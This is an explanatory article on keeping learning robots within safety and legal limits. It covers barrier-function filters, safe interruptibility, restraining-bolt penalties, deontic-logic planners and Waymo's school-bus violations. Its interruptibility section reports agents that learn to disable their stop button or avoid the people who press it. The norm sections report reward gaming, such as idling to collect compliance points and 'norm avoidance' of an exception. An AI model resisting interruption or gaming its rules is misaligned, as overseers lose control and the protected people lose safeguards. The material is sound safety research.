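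The designer of a stop circuit can calculate its failure rate from data on switches and relays. No such data exist for the parts of a neural network, so an engineer must rely much more on testing to estimate a policy's failure rate. After retraining the policy, the engineer has to start counting test hours from zero unless they can show that the old results still apply. Simulation can provide millions of test hours at little expense, but the results put an upper bound on the violation rate only in the simulator.

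### Filters that correct actions at run time

Since a trained policy can still violate constraints, engineers may add a filter between the policy and the motors. One type, called a shield, checks each proposed action against a formal rule and a model of what could happen next. If the action could lead to a violation, the shield replaces it with another.

A control barrier function does this for continuous movement. The engineer defines a function *h*(*x*) of the robot's state *x* that is zero or positive when the robot is safe and negative when it is not. The filter then allows only commands *u* that satisfy

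*ḣ*(*x*, *u*) ≥ −α(*h*(*x*))

where *ḣ* is the rate at which *h* changes under the command. The function α is zero when *h* is zero and increases with *h*. The safety margin may therefore shrink quickly while it is large, but it must shrink more slowly as it approaches zero, and at zero it must not shrink at all. From the commands that pass, the filter selects the one closest to the policy's choice.

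Suppose a robot walks straight towards a boundary. Let *h* be its distance from the boundary in metres, and let α(*h*) be 0.5*h*. The condition then limits the robot's speed, in metres per second, to half of *h*. If the policy commands 1 metre per second, the filter leaves the command unchanged until the robot is 2 metres away. At 1 metre the filter allows only 0.5 metres per second, and the robot never crosses the boundary.

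This guarantee holds at every step, however badly the policy behaves, as long as the model and the state estimate are correct. If the robot is half a metre closer to the line than its sensors indicate, the filter may let it go up to half a metre too far. The example also assumes the robot can change speed instantly. At 5 metres per second and 10 metres from the line, it would need to start slowing at 2.5 metres per second squared. If a wet floor allowed only 1 metre per second squared, the robot would take 12.5 metres to stop, ending 2.5 metres past the line. A legged robot might also fall if the filter made it brake too hard.

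Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2025), in *Guided by Guardrails*, tested a barrier function on a small wheeled robot that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. They assumed the obstacle's position was known and tracked the robot with a motion-capture system, which few workplaces could match. The policy learned to reach the goal when they trained it with the barrier function on. When they switched the barrier function off, the policy drove the robot through the obstacle because it had not learned to avoid collisions.

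A policy trained with the barrier function only as a penalty learned neither to reach the goal nor to avoid the obstacle. The most successful method gradually reduced the filter's influence during training, and the policy learned to do both without the filter. For a robot near people, it would be sensible to train this way and then keep the filter on, so that the robot still has its learned caution if the filter fails.

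Filters can also make a robot less useful. In one of Tayal and Nambi's simulated household tests, a method that learned its barrier function from camera images had a slightly lower average cost than their own method (1.22 compared with 1.44), but it reached the goal without a violation in only 24 per cent of runs, compared with 68 per cent for theirs. Its cost was also above zero, so a barrier function learned from images does not necessarily provide the guarantee that follows from the formula.

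### Learning to avoid being stopped

If a robot keeps learning while people or safety systems can stop it, the stops may affect what it learns, which is sometimes useful. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained real robot arms and counted an attempt as a failure whenever an arm crossed a hard safety limit. Losing the reward should teach the arm to stay within the limit. Stops become a problem when they interrupt a robot that is doing its job correctly.

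Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down outside and carries it in. Each attempt to fetch a box therefore earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner values the outdoor work more.

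A robot could also learn to interfere with its emergency stop. *AI Safety Gridworlds (2017)* includes a simulated room where a learning program can step on a button that disables its own interruption. If a shutdown means no further reward, the program can earn more reward by stepping on the button. A policy cannot disable a properly separated emergency stop circuit, but it could learn to keep the robot away from the people who press the stop button if the robot has received lower rewards near them.

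Orseau and Armstrong propose a property called safe interruptibility. During a stop, an "interruption policy", such as standing still, replaces the robot's own policy. A learning method is safely interruptible if, despite these stops, it eventually learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever stopped the robot again.

Whether a method has this property can depend on a small detail. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both keep an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the future reward from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target that includes the value of the next state *s*′:

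- Q-learning uses *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), where the maximum is over all possible next actions *a*′.
- Sarsa uses *r* + γ *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), where *a*′ is the action the robot actually takes next.

If somebody stops the robot in state *s*′, its next action is to stand still. Sarsa uses that action in its estimate, so it gives a lower value to the action that led to *s*′. Q-learning uses the best available action instead, so the stop does not reduce the estimate. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. They also showed how to correct Sarsa by replacing the action the stop imposed with one drawn from the robot's own policy.

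These proofs cover a much simpler setting than a legged robot's. They assume a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and unlimited exploration. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether all methods that adjust a policy directly could gain the property. According to *AI Safety Gridworlds*, policy-gradient methods do not have it by default, although a simple change sometimes provides it. The algorithm used to train the G1 to squat is a policy-gradient method.

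The theory also requires the robot to ignore some stop commands during learning, with a probability that shrinks towards zero. Otherwise it might never explore the situations in which people always stop it. Ignoring a stop command is acceptable in simulation, but not when it is an emergency stop on a machine near people.

For many robots, the practical solution is to finish training before deployment and then keep the policy fixed, because a fixed policy cannot learn from being stopped. The problem can return if the manufacturer trains the next version on recordings from deployed robots and scores every interrupted run as a failure. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting those runs is also likely to bias the learning. In the warehouse example, the remaining data would include no trips in the rain.

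## Legal norms as penalties: the restraining-bolt experiments

Engineers train legged robots to stay within physical limits that always apply, such as a maximum hip speed. Legal norms (obligations, prohibitions and permissions) are harder to encode because many apply only under certain conditions, have exceptions or conflict with other norms, and some apply only after somebody has broken another norm. One line of research tries to teach a learning agent such norms through extra rewards and penalties. Most of its experiments use simple computer games rather than robots.

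### Duties that follow a broken duty

Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) gives two driving rules as an example:

1. Always keep 10 metres between your vehicle and the vehicles in front and behind.
2. If the vehicle behind is less than 10 metres away, slow down to leave more space in front.

The second rule is a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it applies only once the car has lost the distance that the first rule requires.

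Engineers often write safety requirements in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "until" to ordinary true-or-false logic. If one formula requires a car to keep its distance for the whole trip and to slow down whenever it loses that distance, the second rule adds nothing. A car that always keeps its distance satisfies both rules. Once the car has lost the distance, the formula is false whether or not the car slows down, so it provides no incentive to slow down.

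### Rewarding compliance

In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018) proposed giving each rule its own reward. They named the method after a Star Wars device that restricts what a droid can do.

One restraining-bolt example is a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party. The robot has the locations of the food and the guests. It must serve each guest exactly one drink and one snack, and must not serve alcohol to minors. These requirements depend on the guests' ages and on what they have already been served, which the robot does not perceive.

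The designers write the rule as a logical formula and convert it into an automaton, a state machine that tracks progress towards satisfying it. The robot receives its normal reward for serving people and an extra reward when events satisfy the formula. The robot also receives the automaton's current state, so it can act differently before and after a guest has had a drink.

De Giacomo and colleagues showed that the robot can learn in this way without anyone modeling how its view of the world relates to the facts in the rule. But it only learns to conform "as much as possible". If nothing the robot perceives is related to a guest's age, no reward can teach it which guests are minors, so the grounding gap remains. The researchers also left open how large the extra reward should be.

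### An agent that earns more by idling

Rewarding compliance can go wrong when a norm is conditional. For example, a car on an empty road satisfies the rule "if a pedestrian is present, stop" at every step, because in logic an "if–then" statement is true whenever its condition is false.

Suppose a car earns 10 points for arriving after 5 steps, and 1 point for every step at which the rule holds. On an empty road, it earns 10 + 5 = 15 points by driving to its destination. If it idles for 50 steps instead, it earns 50. Lowering the per-step reward below about 0.22 points would make driving the better choice, but it would also give the car less reason to obey the rule when obeying means losing other points.

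Sometimes no reward for compliance can make an agent obey a norm. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan demonstrated this in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (2024) with a game in which a merchant gathers wood and ore and sells them at a market. The merchant earns 50 points for extracting a resource and 100 for delivering it, and a norm forbids cutting wood. The game discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. A merchant that leaves the tree alone gives up 50 + 100 × 0.9⁶ ≈ 103.1 points, discounted to the moment it would have cut the wood. The reward for compliance must therefore exceed 103.1 points per step.

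However, the merchant starts in a dangerous area where bandits attack. If compliance earns more than about 60 points per step, the merchant does better by staying there and making 15 hopeless attempts to escape, because it earns those points for every step in which it isn't cutting wood. The reward would therefore have to be both above 103.1 and below about 60, which is impossible.

### Punishing violations

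The 2024 paper solved this by penalising violations instead. Let *p* mean that a pedestrian is present and *s* that the car stops. The original method rewards the agent while □(*p* → *s*) holds, meaning "always, if *p* then *s*". The new version, called a normative restraining bolt, penalises the agent when ◇(*p* ∧ ¬*s*) becomes true, meaning "at some point, *p* and not *s*". On the empty road, the car now earns 10 points for driving and nothing for idling.

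Separate penalties also preserve the contrary-to-duty obligation. If a car loses 5 points for failing to keep the 10-metre distance and another 5 for then failing to slow down, it can still avoid the second penalty after incurring the first. The automaton resets after a violation so that the agent has a reason to avoid the next one.

In one test, the merchant had to stay out of dangerous areas and, if attacked in one, surrender its goods rather than fight. Neufeld and colleagues set the penalties by hand at 5 points for entering and 120 for failing to surrender. They forced the merchant through the first dangerous area, where it surrendered its goods. It then avoided the second area, although the route through it offered more resources. Without the reset, it would have had no reason to avoid that area, because it would have faced the penalty whether or not it entered.

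The method handles an exception by cancelling the penalty. The penalty for cutting wood was 100 points, but a merchant carrying no wood got those points back, and the merchant cut wood exactly once.

### Ranking norms and calculating penalties

Setting penalties by trial and error becomes difficult when norms conflict. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan's *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025) has the designer rank the norms and an algorithm set the penalties. In multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), the agent keeps a separate score for each goal. Here each norm is a goal, and so is the merchant's trade.

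The algorithm first finds the policies that would be best under some combination of penalties. It then picks the one that best satisfies the highest-ranked norm, breaking ties with the next norm, and so on down the ranking. Finally, it calculates the smallest penalties that make this policy the most rewarding. Unlike the multipliers used to train legged robots, these penalties are fixed before training begins.

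The researchers tested the method on the merchant game.

| Test | Norm | Penalty | Merchant's behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Reach the market before sunset (ranked first) | 15.5 | Crossed one dangerous area because there was no other way to the market |
| | Stay out of dangerous areas | 57.5 | Avoided the second area, despite the extra resources |
| Broken duty | Stay out of dangerous areas | 2.9 | Entered the first area when forced, then avoided the second |
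| | Surrender goods if attacked there | 67.7 | Surrendered its goods |
| Rule change | Do not cut wood | 88.1 | Left the first tree alone |
| | From step 15, may cut wood if carrying none | −88.1 (cancels the penalty) | Cut wood from the second tree, then stopped |

In the conflict test, the norm ranked first has the smaller penalty, probably because the merchant already earns points by selling goods at the market and needs little extra incentive to go there. A penalty's size therefore does not show how important the norm is. An inspector who wanted to know which duty came first would have to look at the ranking.

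Because the agent keeps a separate score for each norm, a designer can switch a norm on or off without retraining the agent, although the penalties may need recalculating. A designer could use this to give a delivery robot a school-zone rule that applies only at certain hours.

The main drawback is the amount of computation. For the conflict test, with two norms in a small grid, calculating the penalties took about two and a half hours and up to 256 gigabytes of memory. In the worst case, the computation grows exponentially with the number of situations the agent can be in.

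### What the theorem guarantees

Neufeld and colleagues proved that a "maximally compliant" policy minimises, for every norm at once, the expected discounted number of violations:

E[Σ γᵗ *v*(*t*)]

Here *v*(*t*) is 1 if the agent violates the norm at step *t* and 0 otherwise, and γ is the discount factor. Such a policy exists if the norms never conflict, meaning that in every situation at least one action is best for all of them. If they can conflict, the designer must rank them from first to last. The policy then minimises violations of the top norm, and of each lower norm as far as possible without adding violations of the norms above it.

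This guarantee holds only if the agent has learned optimal behaviour. In a small grid, the agent can try every action in every situation many times and store the results in a table. A robot with cameras and a neural network cannot do this, and its training may stop at a policy that is good but not optimal.

Later experiments show how much this condition matters. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) trained neural networks to play Pac-Man under various norms. In one test, a norm forbade eating ghosts, while a higher-priority norm required eating one before the score reached 100. They compared two standard learning algorithms, using the same penalties and 20 million training steps for each. Agents trained with one algorithm missed the deadline in 3.6 per cent of games and won 82 per cent, while those trained with the other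 missed it in 41 per cent and won 18 per cent.

Even an optimal policy only minimizes violations, and the minimum may still be more than the law allows. The count it minimizes is also an average that gives less weight to later violations. With a discount factor of 0.9, a violation 20 steps from now counts for about 0.12 of one now, so the policy would commit eight violations at that point to avoid a single immediate one. A court would not normally treat an injury as less serious because it happened later in the trip.

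The theorem also assumes that the software correctly identifies the facts each norm depends on, such as whether a pedestrian is present. According to the 2026 paper, recognition errors would lead to unjustified penalties and missed violations. When the Pac-Man agents learned from images of the game instead of a prepared list of facts, training failed to produce good policies for the conflicting norms.

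### How far a ranking matches legal priority

Some legal norms take priority over others. For example, a statute overrides a city's by-law, and an ambulance on an emergency call may pass a red light. A designer can represent the first priority as a ranking and the second as an exception.

But under a strict ranking, even a small breach of a higher norm counts as worse than a large breach of a lower one. If a delivery robot's designer ranks "stay off the road" above "do not block the sidewalk", the robot would block a wheelchair user for an hour to avoid putting one wheel on the road for a second. Most people would expect the law to allow the brief breach.

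Neufeld and colleagues describe a self-driving car whose top norm is to avoid collisions. Because every trip carries some risk, a strict ranking of norms would keep the car in the garage. Their 2026 method softens the ranking by giving each norm several times the weight of the one just below it. The method tries many combinations of penalties and uses these weights to score each resulting policy. With a factor of 10, cutting violations of the higher norm by one percentage point (as a share of the maximum possible) counts as much as cutting violations of the lower norm by ten points.

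With the Pac-Man agents, raising this factor only marginally improved compliance with the top norm and led to many more violations of the lower one. A softer ranking gave better results overall. The search still takes a lot of computation, because it tested 100 combinations of penalties and trained five policies for each. If every policy took about five hours, as in the longest training runs, the search would take roughly 2,500 hours on a single processor core.

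A simpler approach is to set a tolerance. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) gives an example of three actions with expected violations of 0, 0.2 and 1 and rewards of 10, 15 and 20. An agent using a strict ranking selects the first action, while an agent with a tolerance of 0.3 violations selects the second.

Both methods require somebody to choose a number that the law does not specify. The choice between a tolerance of 0.3 and 0.03 may determine how often a robot endangers a pedestrian to save time. A programmer could easily make this judgement without realising it is a legal one.

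### Is it a prohibition or a price?

Critics could fairly object that a penalty only discourages what the law prohibits, because an agent will commit any violation that gains it more reward than the penalty takes away.

The 2025 method partly answers the objection, because its penalties are large enough to outweigh any gain from a violation, unless a higher-ranked norm requires one. The penalties work only in the environment for which they were calculated. In the 2024 example, a penalty of 104 points stops the merchant cutting wood, which is worth 103.1 points. If the market paid 200 points for wood instead of 100, cutting it would be worth about 156 points, and a merchant retrained with the old penalty would cut the tree. A manufacturer that retrains a delivery robot with a larger bonus for speed would have to recalculate every penalty.

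Another possible answer is that law also works through sanctions. The normative restraining bolt follows the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who analysed an obligation as a rule whose violation necessarily leads to a sanction. But paying a fine does not make the conduct lawful. A robotaxi company that treated traffic fines as a business expense could lose its permit even if it paid promptly. Under the restraining bolt, penalty points are the only consequence, and they apply only during training.

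Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, keep the norm out of the reward altogether. They treat it as a logical constraint and look for the most rewarding policy among those that satisfy it. In their example, medication should follow breakfast except on fasting days, but a home-care robot might save time by doing its tasks in the wrong order. Under this approach, no amount of time saved can justify breaking the constraint.

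This is closer to a legal prohibition, although the constraint may be probabilistic, such as reaching a goal safely at least half the time. The algorithm guarantees only a local optimum, a policy that small changes cannot improve. Makarova and Abbas do not yet deal with conflicting norms. If no policy satisfies the constraint, the method has no policy to choose, whereas an agent with penalties can still pick the least serious violation.

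That flexibility is useful in an emergency. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025) uses penalties to help a simulated self-driving car choose between plans that break different traffic rules. A car taking somebody to hospital could roll through a stop sign at an empty junction but still stop for people crossing. Penalties suit such choices better than they suit an absolute ban.

### Cause, attempt and intent

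A list of violations also leaves out much of what decides legal responsibility. *What criminal and civil law tells us about Safe RL techniques* (Ashton, 2021) sorts laws by what a learning agent would need in order to obey them.

A speed limit is the easiest kind of law to encode, because it depends only on the agent's current state. Careless driving can depend on a sequence of actions, so the agent needs a memory. Restraining bolts provide one, because the automaton records what has already happened. Ashton also pointed out that laws can conflict and may need an order of priority, which the 2025 version of the restraining bolt provides.

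Other laws depend on causation. British financial rules forbid a trading algorithm to cause or contribute to a disorderly market, but a market can become disorderly for other reasons. The driving example raises the same problem. If another car cuts in and leaves a gap of 6 metres, a simple penalty for being closer than 10 metres applies even though the robot's car did nothing wrong. To avoid this, the designer would have to define the violation by which car closed the gap, and the software would have to identify that car.

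Attempts are crimes even when the harm never happens, but a penalty for hitting a pedestrian does not apply to a near miss. Penalising dangerous approaches as well would require a model of what was likely to happen, which many learning methods lack. Some offences also require intent, which is even harder to encode, and Ashton found no temporal logic that could express it.

Intent also matters when an agent creates the conditions for an exception itself. Suppose a driverless tram may exceed its usual speed limit only when it is running late. It could earn more by waiting at a stop to collect extra passengers, then using the exception to speed. Alcaraz calls this "norm avoidance" because the agent follows the letter of the norm but defeats its purpose.

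Alcaraz's remedy uses causation as a substitute for intent. He treats the agent as responsible for an exception if another available action would have made the exception less likely, and then discourages the agent from exploiting it. He compared methods on six small test cases. An agent that only maximised reward behaved correctly in one case, and the most elaborate method succeeded in all six. Because he designed the cases himself and they contain no chance events, the results show that the idea can work but not how often it would work on a street.

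### Norms that nobody has written down

All these methods require somebody to state the norms in advance, but standards such as reasonable care often depend on unwritten local customs. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) tested whether AI agents can work out such norms for themselves. An agent enters a simulated café, shop or similar place as a newcomer. The place has a hidden and arbitrary rule, such as which door to use or what shape a queue should take. Nothing physically prevents a violation, but a red cross appears on anyone who commits one. The agent has 200 steps to work out the rule and is then tested in new situations.

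The best language model completed its task without a violation in 55.3 per cent of tests. The models sometimes corrected themselves after being sanctioned, but they learned little from watching others. A robot with the same weakness would have to break a norm, perhaps harming someone, before it could learn the norm.

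## Bright-line rules in the planner: a simulated robot arm and robotaxis at school buses

The penalties in a restraining bolt apply only during training. Engineers can also put a legal rule into the planner, so that the software rejects unlawful actions before the robot takes them. The easiest rules to build in are bright-line rules, whose wording seems to leave nothing to judgement, such as "keep out of this cell" or "stop for a school bus". Even these have proved hard to enforce on a simulated robot arm and on Waymo's robotaxis in Texas and Georgia.

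### A forbidden cell and a coloured sign

Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, simulated a robot arm that pushes a 9-centimetre cube across a three-by-three grid of cells, each 13.3 centimetres wide. A rule forbids the cube to enter the centre cell. In each of eight tasks, the cube starts in an outer cell and has to reach the opposite cell, so the straight route always crosses the centre. Each type of agent attempted every task 50 times with small variations, for 400 runs per type.

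A sign can lift the ban. Early in each run it turns yellow, and the robot must push the cube into a yellow check-in cell. If the cube has stayed out of the centre until then, the sign turns green and the cube may cross. Otherwise, the sign turns red and the robot must stop moving. The researchers compare the check-in to scanning a key card at a checkpoint. It also resembles the restricted zones proposed for US drones, which some pilots could cross if they first notified the site.

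### Defeasible deontic logic

The researchers wrote their rules in defeasible deontic logic. Deontic logic deals with obligations, prohibitions and permissions. "Defeasible" means that a rule's conclusion holds only as long as no stronger rule defeats it, much as a legal exception overrides a general ban. Two of the rules are:

- R2: *cube* ⇒ᴼ ¬*in_cell(4)*. The cube must not be in cell 4, the centre.
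- R4: *sign(green)* ⇒ᴾ *in_cell(4)*. If the sign is green, the cube may be in cell 4.

The double arrow marks a defeasible rule, O stands for an obligation, P for a permission and ¬ for "not". A separate line, R4 > R2, gives R4 priority when both rules apply. While the sign is yellow, only R2 applies, so the cube must stay out. When the sign turns green, both rules apply and R4 takes priority, so the cube may enter. In ordinary logic, the two conclusions would contradict each other.

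The exception is a separate rule, so somebody can add or remove one without rewriting the ban. Waldner and colleagues tested changing the law mid-run. At the third step they turned the sign white and inserted a new rule requiring the cube to return to its starting cell. In 152 of the 400 runs the cube was in the centre at that moment, and in 112 of those it had a valid green permission, which the change cancelled. A contrary-to-duty obligation then required the robot to move the cube to the nearest legal cell. The robot had done so by the next step in 114 of the 152 runs.

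### How a verdict removes actions from the plan

The verdict "the cube must not be in cell 4" restricts the cube's position, but the planner chooses pushes, so it has to predict where each push would leave the cube. It starts with a camera image and the arm's joint readings. From these, a neural network called a world model predicts the scene after each possible push. A smaller network, called a probe, reads the cube's position from that prediction.

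The planner builds a tree of possible pushes, up to three deep. If the probe locates the cube in a position the verdict forbids, the planner deletes that push and doesn't explore what could follow it. It then picks a remaining branch that reaches the goal or, if none does, the one that ends nearest to it. The arm makes only the first push, then the planner takes a new image and starts again. This works much like the shields described for legged robots, with legal rules determining which actions to block.

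The legal reasoning took 16.6 milliseconds per decision, while the planner needed 12.5 seconds per push. At 25 mph, a car would travel 19 centimetres during the legal reasoning and 140 metres during the planning. The planner is far too slow for traffic, but not because of the legal reasoning.

### Ignoring, pricing and removing illegal pushes

The researchers compared three agents with the same camera, world model and planner. The first ignored the law. The second received a penalty for each violation, equal to half a cell of progress towards the goal, so it crossed the centre whenever the shortcut gained more than that. The third removed illegal pushes from its plan. The table covers only the ban on the centre cell, and a run counts as compliant only if no part of the cube entered that cell.

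| How the agent treats the law | Obeyed the ban | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 11.3% | 99.8% |
| Prices violations | 44.8% | 95.8% |
| Removes illegal pushes | 65.5% | 66.2% |

Under the full set of rules, the agent that removed illegal pushes complied in 64.7 per cent of runs. Its success rate was almost the same because an unlawful entry turned the sign red, and the robot then had to stop before reaching the goal. The agent moved the cube into the centre less often while the ban applied, doing so on 7.4 per cent of the decisions where it could, compared with 53.5 per cent when the sign was green.

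A compliance rate of 64.7 per cent is low for a control that is meant to block every illegal action. The planner is designed never to choose a push that it predicts will be illegal. Most of the violations came from pushes that it wrongly predicted would be legal.

### Errors about where the cube is

To measure the effect of such errors, Waldner and colleagues gave the same agent the cube's true position from the simulator. Compliance rose to 93 per cent. They attribute the difference of 28.3 percentage points to the grounding gap and treat the remaining shortfall as a limit of the simulated environment.

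On average, the predicted position was 3.1 centimetres from the true one. A 9-centimetre cube in the middle of a 13.3-centimetre cell is only about 2.2 centimetres from the next cell, so an average error in the wrong direction is enough to put part of the cube into that cell. One error in ten was larger than 6.7 centimetres, and one in a hundred was larger than 19 centimetres, which is more than the width of a cell.

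Factual errors also triggered duties that did not apply. For the agent that removed illegal pushes, the obligation to leave the centre took effect 129 times, 68 of them when the cube was not in the centre. The robot then had to interrupt its task to repair a violation it had not committed. Compliance scores do not count this harm, which could be serious outside a simulator. A delivery robot that wrongly concluded it had rolled into the road might swerve back across the sidewalk and hit somebody. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian also applied a rule to wrong facts.

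The researchers reduced the problem by adding a margin. When the planner checked a push, it treated the cube as 4 centimetres larger than it was. Compliance rose from 64.7 to 88.7 per cent, and the success rate also rose.

The margin cannot be much wider. The cube has only 4.3 centimetres of spare width in the cells beside the centre, so a 5-centimetre margin would force it to hang over the edge of the grid to get past, which another rule forbids. A margin of 19 centimetres, enough for all but the worst 1 per cent of errors, would cover the entire grid. Waldner and colleagues suggest handling these rare large errors with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to calculate a margin that should be sufficient with a chosen probability. This could replace a result based on tests with a bound on the failure rate, provided that later errors resemble the earlier ones.

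### Four readings of one ban

R2 looks clear but can be read in four ways. "In cell 4" could refer to the cube's centre point or to any part of the cube, and the ban could apply along the cube's whole path or only where it comes to rest between pushes. Waldner and colleagues rescored the same runs under all four readings. The figures are the percentages of runs that complied.

| Reading of the ban | Ignores the law | Prices violations | Removes illegal pushes |
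|---|---|---|---|
| Centre point, at rest | 35.2% | 68.0% | 97.8% |
| Centre point, whole path | 13.8% | 55.7% | 94.8% |
| Any part of the cube, at rest | 13.0% | 49.7% | 83.3% |
| Any part of the cube, whole path | 11.3% | 44.8% | 65.5% |

The score for the agent that removed illegal pushes changed by 32.3 percentage points depending on how the rule was read, although the robot's movements were identical. A manufacturer could truthfully report either 98 per cent or 66 per cent compliance from the same recordings. The paper calls this interpretation gap the "ontological isomorphism gap". The researchers noticed how many readings were possible only when they built the environment and tried to enforce the rule, and they doubt that a legislator drafting it would ever see the problem. They recommend publishing each rule with the measurement its drafters had in mind.

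Rescoring shows only how the reading affects the score. If the engineers had built the planner to enforce the centre-point reading, the robot would probably have pushed the cube closer to the line, and a different share of runs would have complied.

The right reading of the ban depends on its purpose. If the centre cell were a hot plate, even brief contact would matter. It might be enough for the cube never to stop there if the cell were a parking space for another machine. A judge could ask about the purpose, but the encoded rule does not state it.

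For every decision, the system logs the rule that applied, the facts behind it and the verdict. By comparing this log with the cube's true position, the researchers could tell whether a failure came from perception or from reasoning. The true position is known in a simulator, but an investigator on a real street would need independent evidence such as video.

### "Unless" clauses and robot constitutions

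Defeasible deontic logic is hard to read without training. SLEEC rules, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms they cover, are closer to ordinary sentences. Each has a trigger, a response, sometimes a deadline, and exceptions that begin with "unless". The two rules about the centre cell might become "when the cube moves, keep it out of the centre, unless the sign is green". A nurse or a lawyer could check that sentence, and software can search a collection of such rules for conflicts before anybody builds the robot. Each exception is written into the rule it limits, so a reader sees both together, but adding an exception later means editing the original rule.

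A robot constitution is a list of natural-language instructions for the AI model that selects or checks a robot's tasks. In AutoRT, a system that Google DeepMind presented in 2024, a language model proposed tasks for a group of robots and screened those tasks against rules such as not handling sharp objects. Because the model has to interpret the rules, a constitution can cover situations that nobody listed in advance, but nobody can be sure that the model will interpret them consistently. DeepMind also kept conventional safeguards, including an automatic stop when the force on a joint became too high and a supervisor with an off switch.

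Both gaps remain with either format, because a robot still has to recognise a green sign or a sharp object, and a person or system still has to determine whether a cube with one corner over the line is in the centre.

### The duty to stop for a school bus

American school buses flash red lights and swing out an arm with a stop sign while children get on or off. In Texas, drivers approaching a stopped bus that displays these signals must stop and remain stopped, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

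This rule also requires interpretation. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) to Waymo covers passing a bus that is preparing to load, is loading or has nearly finished, and passing one at any time while its stop arm is out. A planner needs an exact moment when the duty to stop begins. At 35 mph, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs about 32 metres to stop. If the arm starts to move when the car is 20 metres away, the car must brake much harder or pass the bus.

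Few of the documented Waymo cases seem to depend on such fine timing. In Atlanta on 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car came out of a side street on the right of a school bus with its lights flashing and arms out. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and continued along its other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought similar earlier incidents were very likely.

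FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that cameras on the Austin school district's buses recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars between 19 August and 14 November.

### A planning error, and the violations it does not explain

Waymo filed its explanation on 10 December in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's software includes features that keep the car from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A 20 August release changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus as being in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and made it drive on to clear the path.

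In this account, the car had recognised the bus and begun to obey the duty to stay put. It then made a wrong prediction, and the planner put keeping out of the way ahead of that duty. Waymo's fix reversed the order, much as a line such as R4 > R2 sets which of two rules prevails. If the order had been right from the start, the wrong prediction would have done little harm, because the car would have waited anyway.

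Koopman, who had also criticised Cruise's design, doubts that this is the full explanation. Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* points out that many of the videos show cars that did not visibly stop or even slow down. The cars that stopped and then went on generally did not move in a way that would have cleared a path for the bus, and a bus that is loading children does not need a clear path.

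The numbers support Koopman. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. Even if all 12 came from Austin, seven of the district's 19 recorded violations had another cause or one that Waymo had not established. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools counted nine violations since May 2025, which suggests that some happened before the August release.

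The public record does not show why some cars never slowed down. The software may have missed the bus, seen the bus but not its signals, or recognised both and still planned to pass. Kris Hafezizadeh, the Austin district's transport director, said that the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. That would be an error of interpretation, since a driver may leave a stop sign after stopping but must wait for a bus. On video it looks the same as the priority error that Waymo described, but a log like the one in the cube experiment could show which error occurred. NHTSA asked Waymo to explain the decisions behind each violation and, where video was not enough, to provide extra recordings of what the software perceived and planned.

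### A remote worker's wrong answer

The cause is clearer for one violation after the recall. On 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out while it picked up children on a road with no central divider. According to NTSB's preliminary account, an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus illegally, four of them before the Waymo car moved.

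The car had applied the rule correctly up to that point, and its question was about the very fact the duty depended on. The failure was therefore one of perception, but the last and decisive mistake was the worker's answer, "No". The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its account does not explain that answer. The video may have been poor, or passing cars may have made the bus look inactive.

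The planner let a one-word answer from a person in Michigan end the stop. A more cautious design would let the car go only if its own sensors also detected that the lights were off and the arms folded. If the person's answer and the sensor readings conflicted, the car would wait. This wait would usually end when the bus had finished loading, unlike the waits for confirmation during the San Francisco blackout.

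It is unclear how many other violations involved remote staff. Senator Markey's office asked seven driverless-car companies, including Waymo, how often these workers intervene, and all refused to say.

### Violations after the software fix

Waymo installed its fix between 5 and 17 November 2025. On 20 November, the Austin district's lawyer wrote that Waymo's cars had committed five violations since the company announced the updates in its letter of 5 November. Some of those cars may not have received the new software yet. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. On 24 November, Tanya Topka, head of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall.

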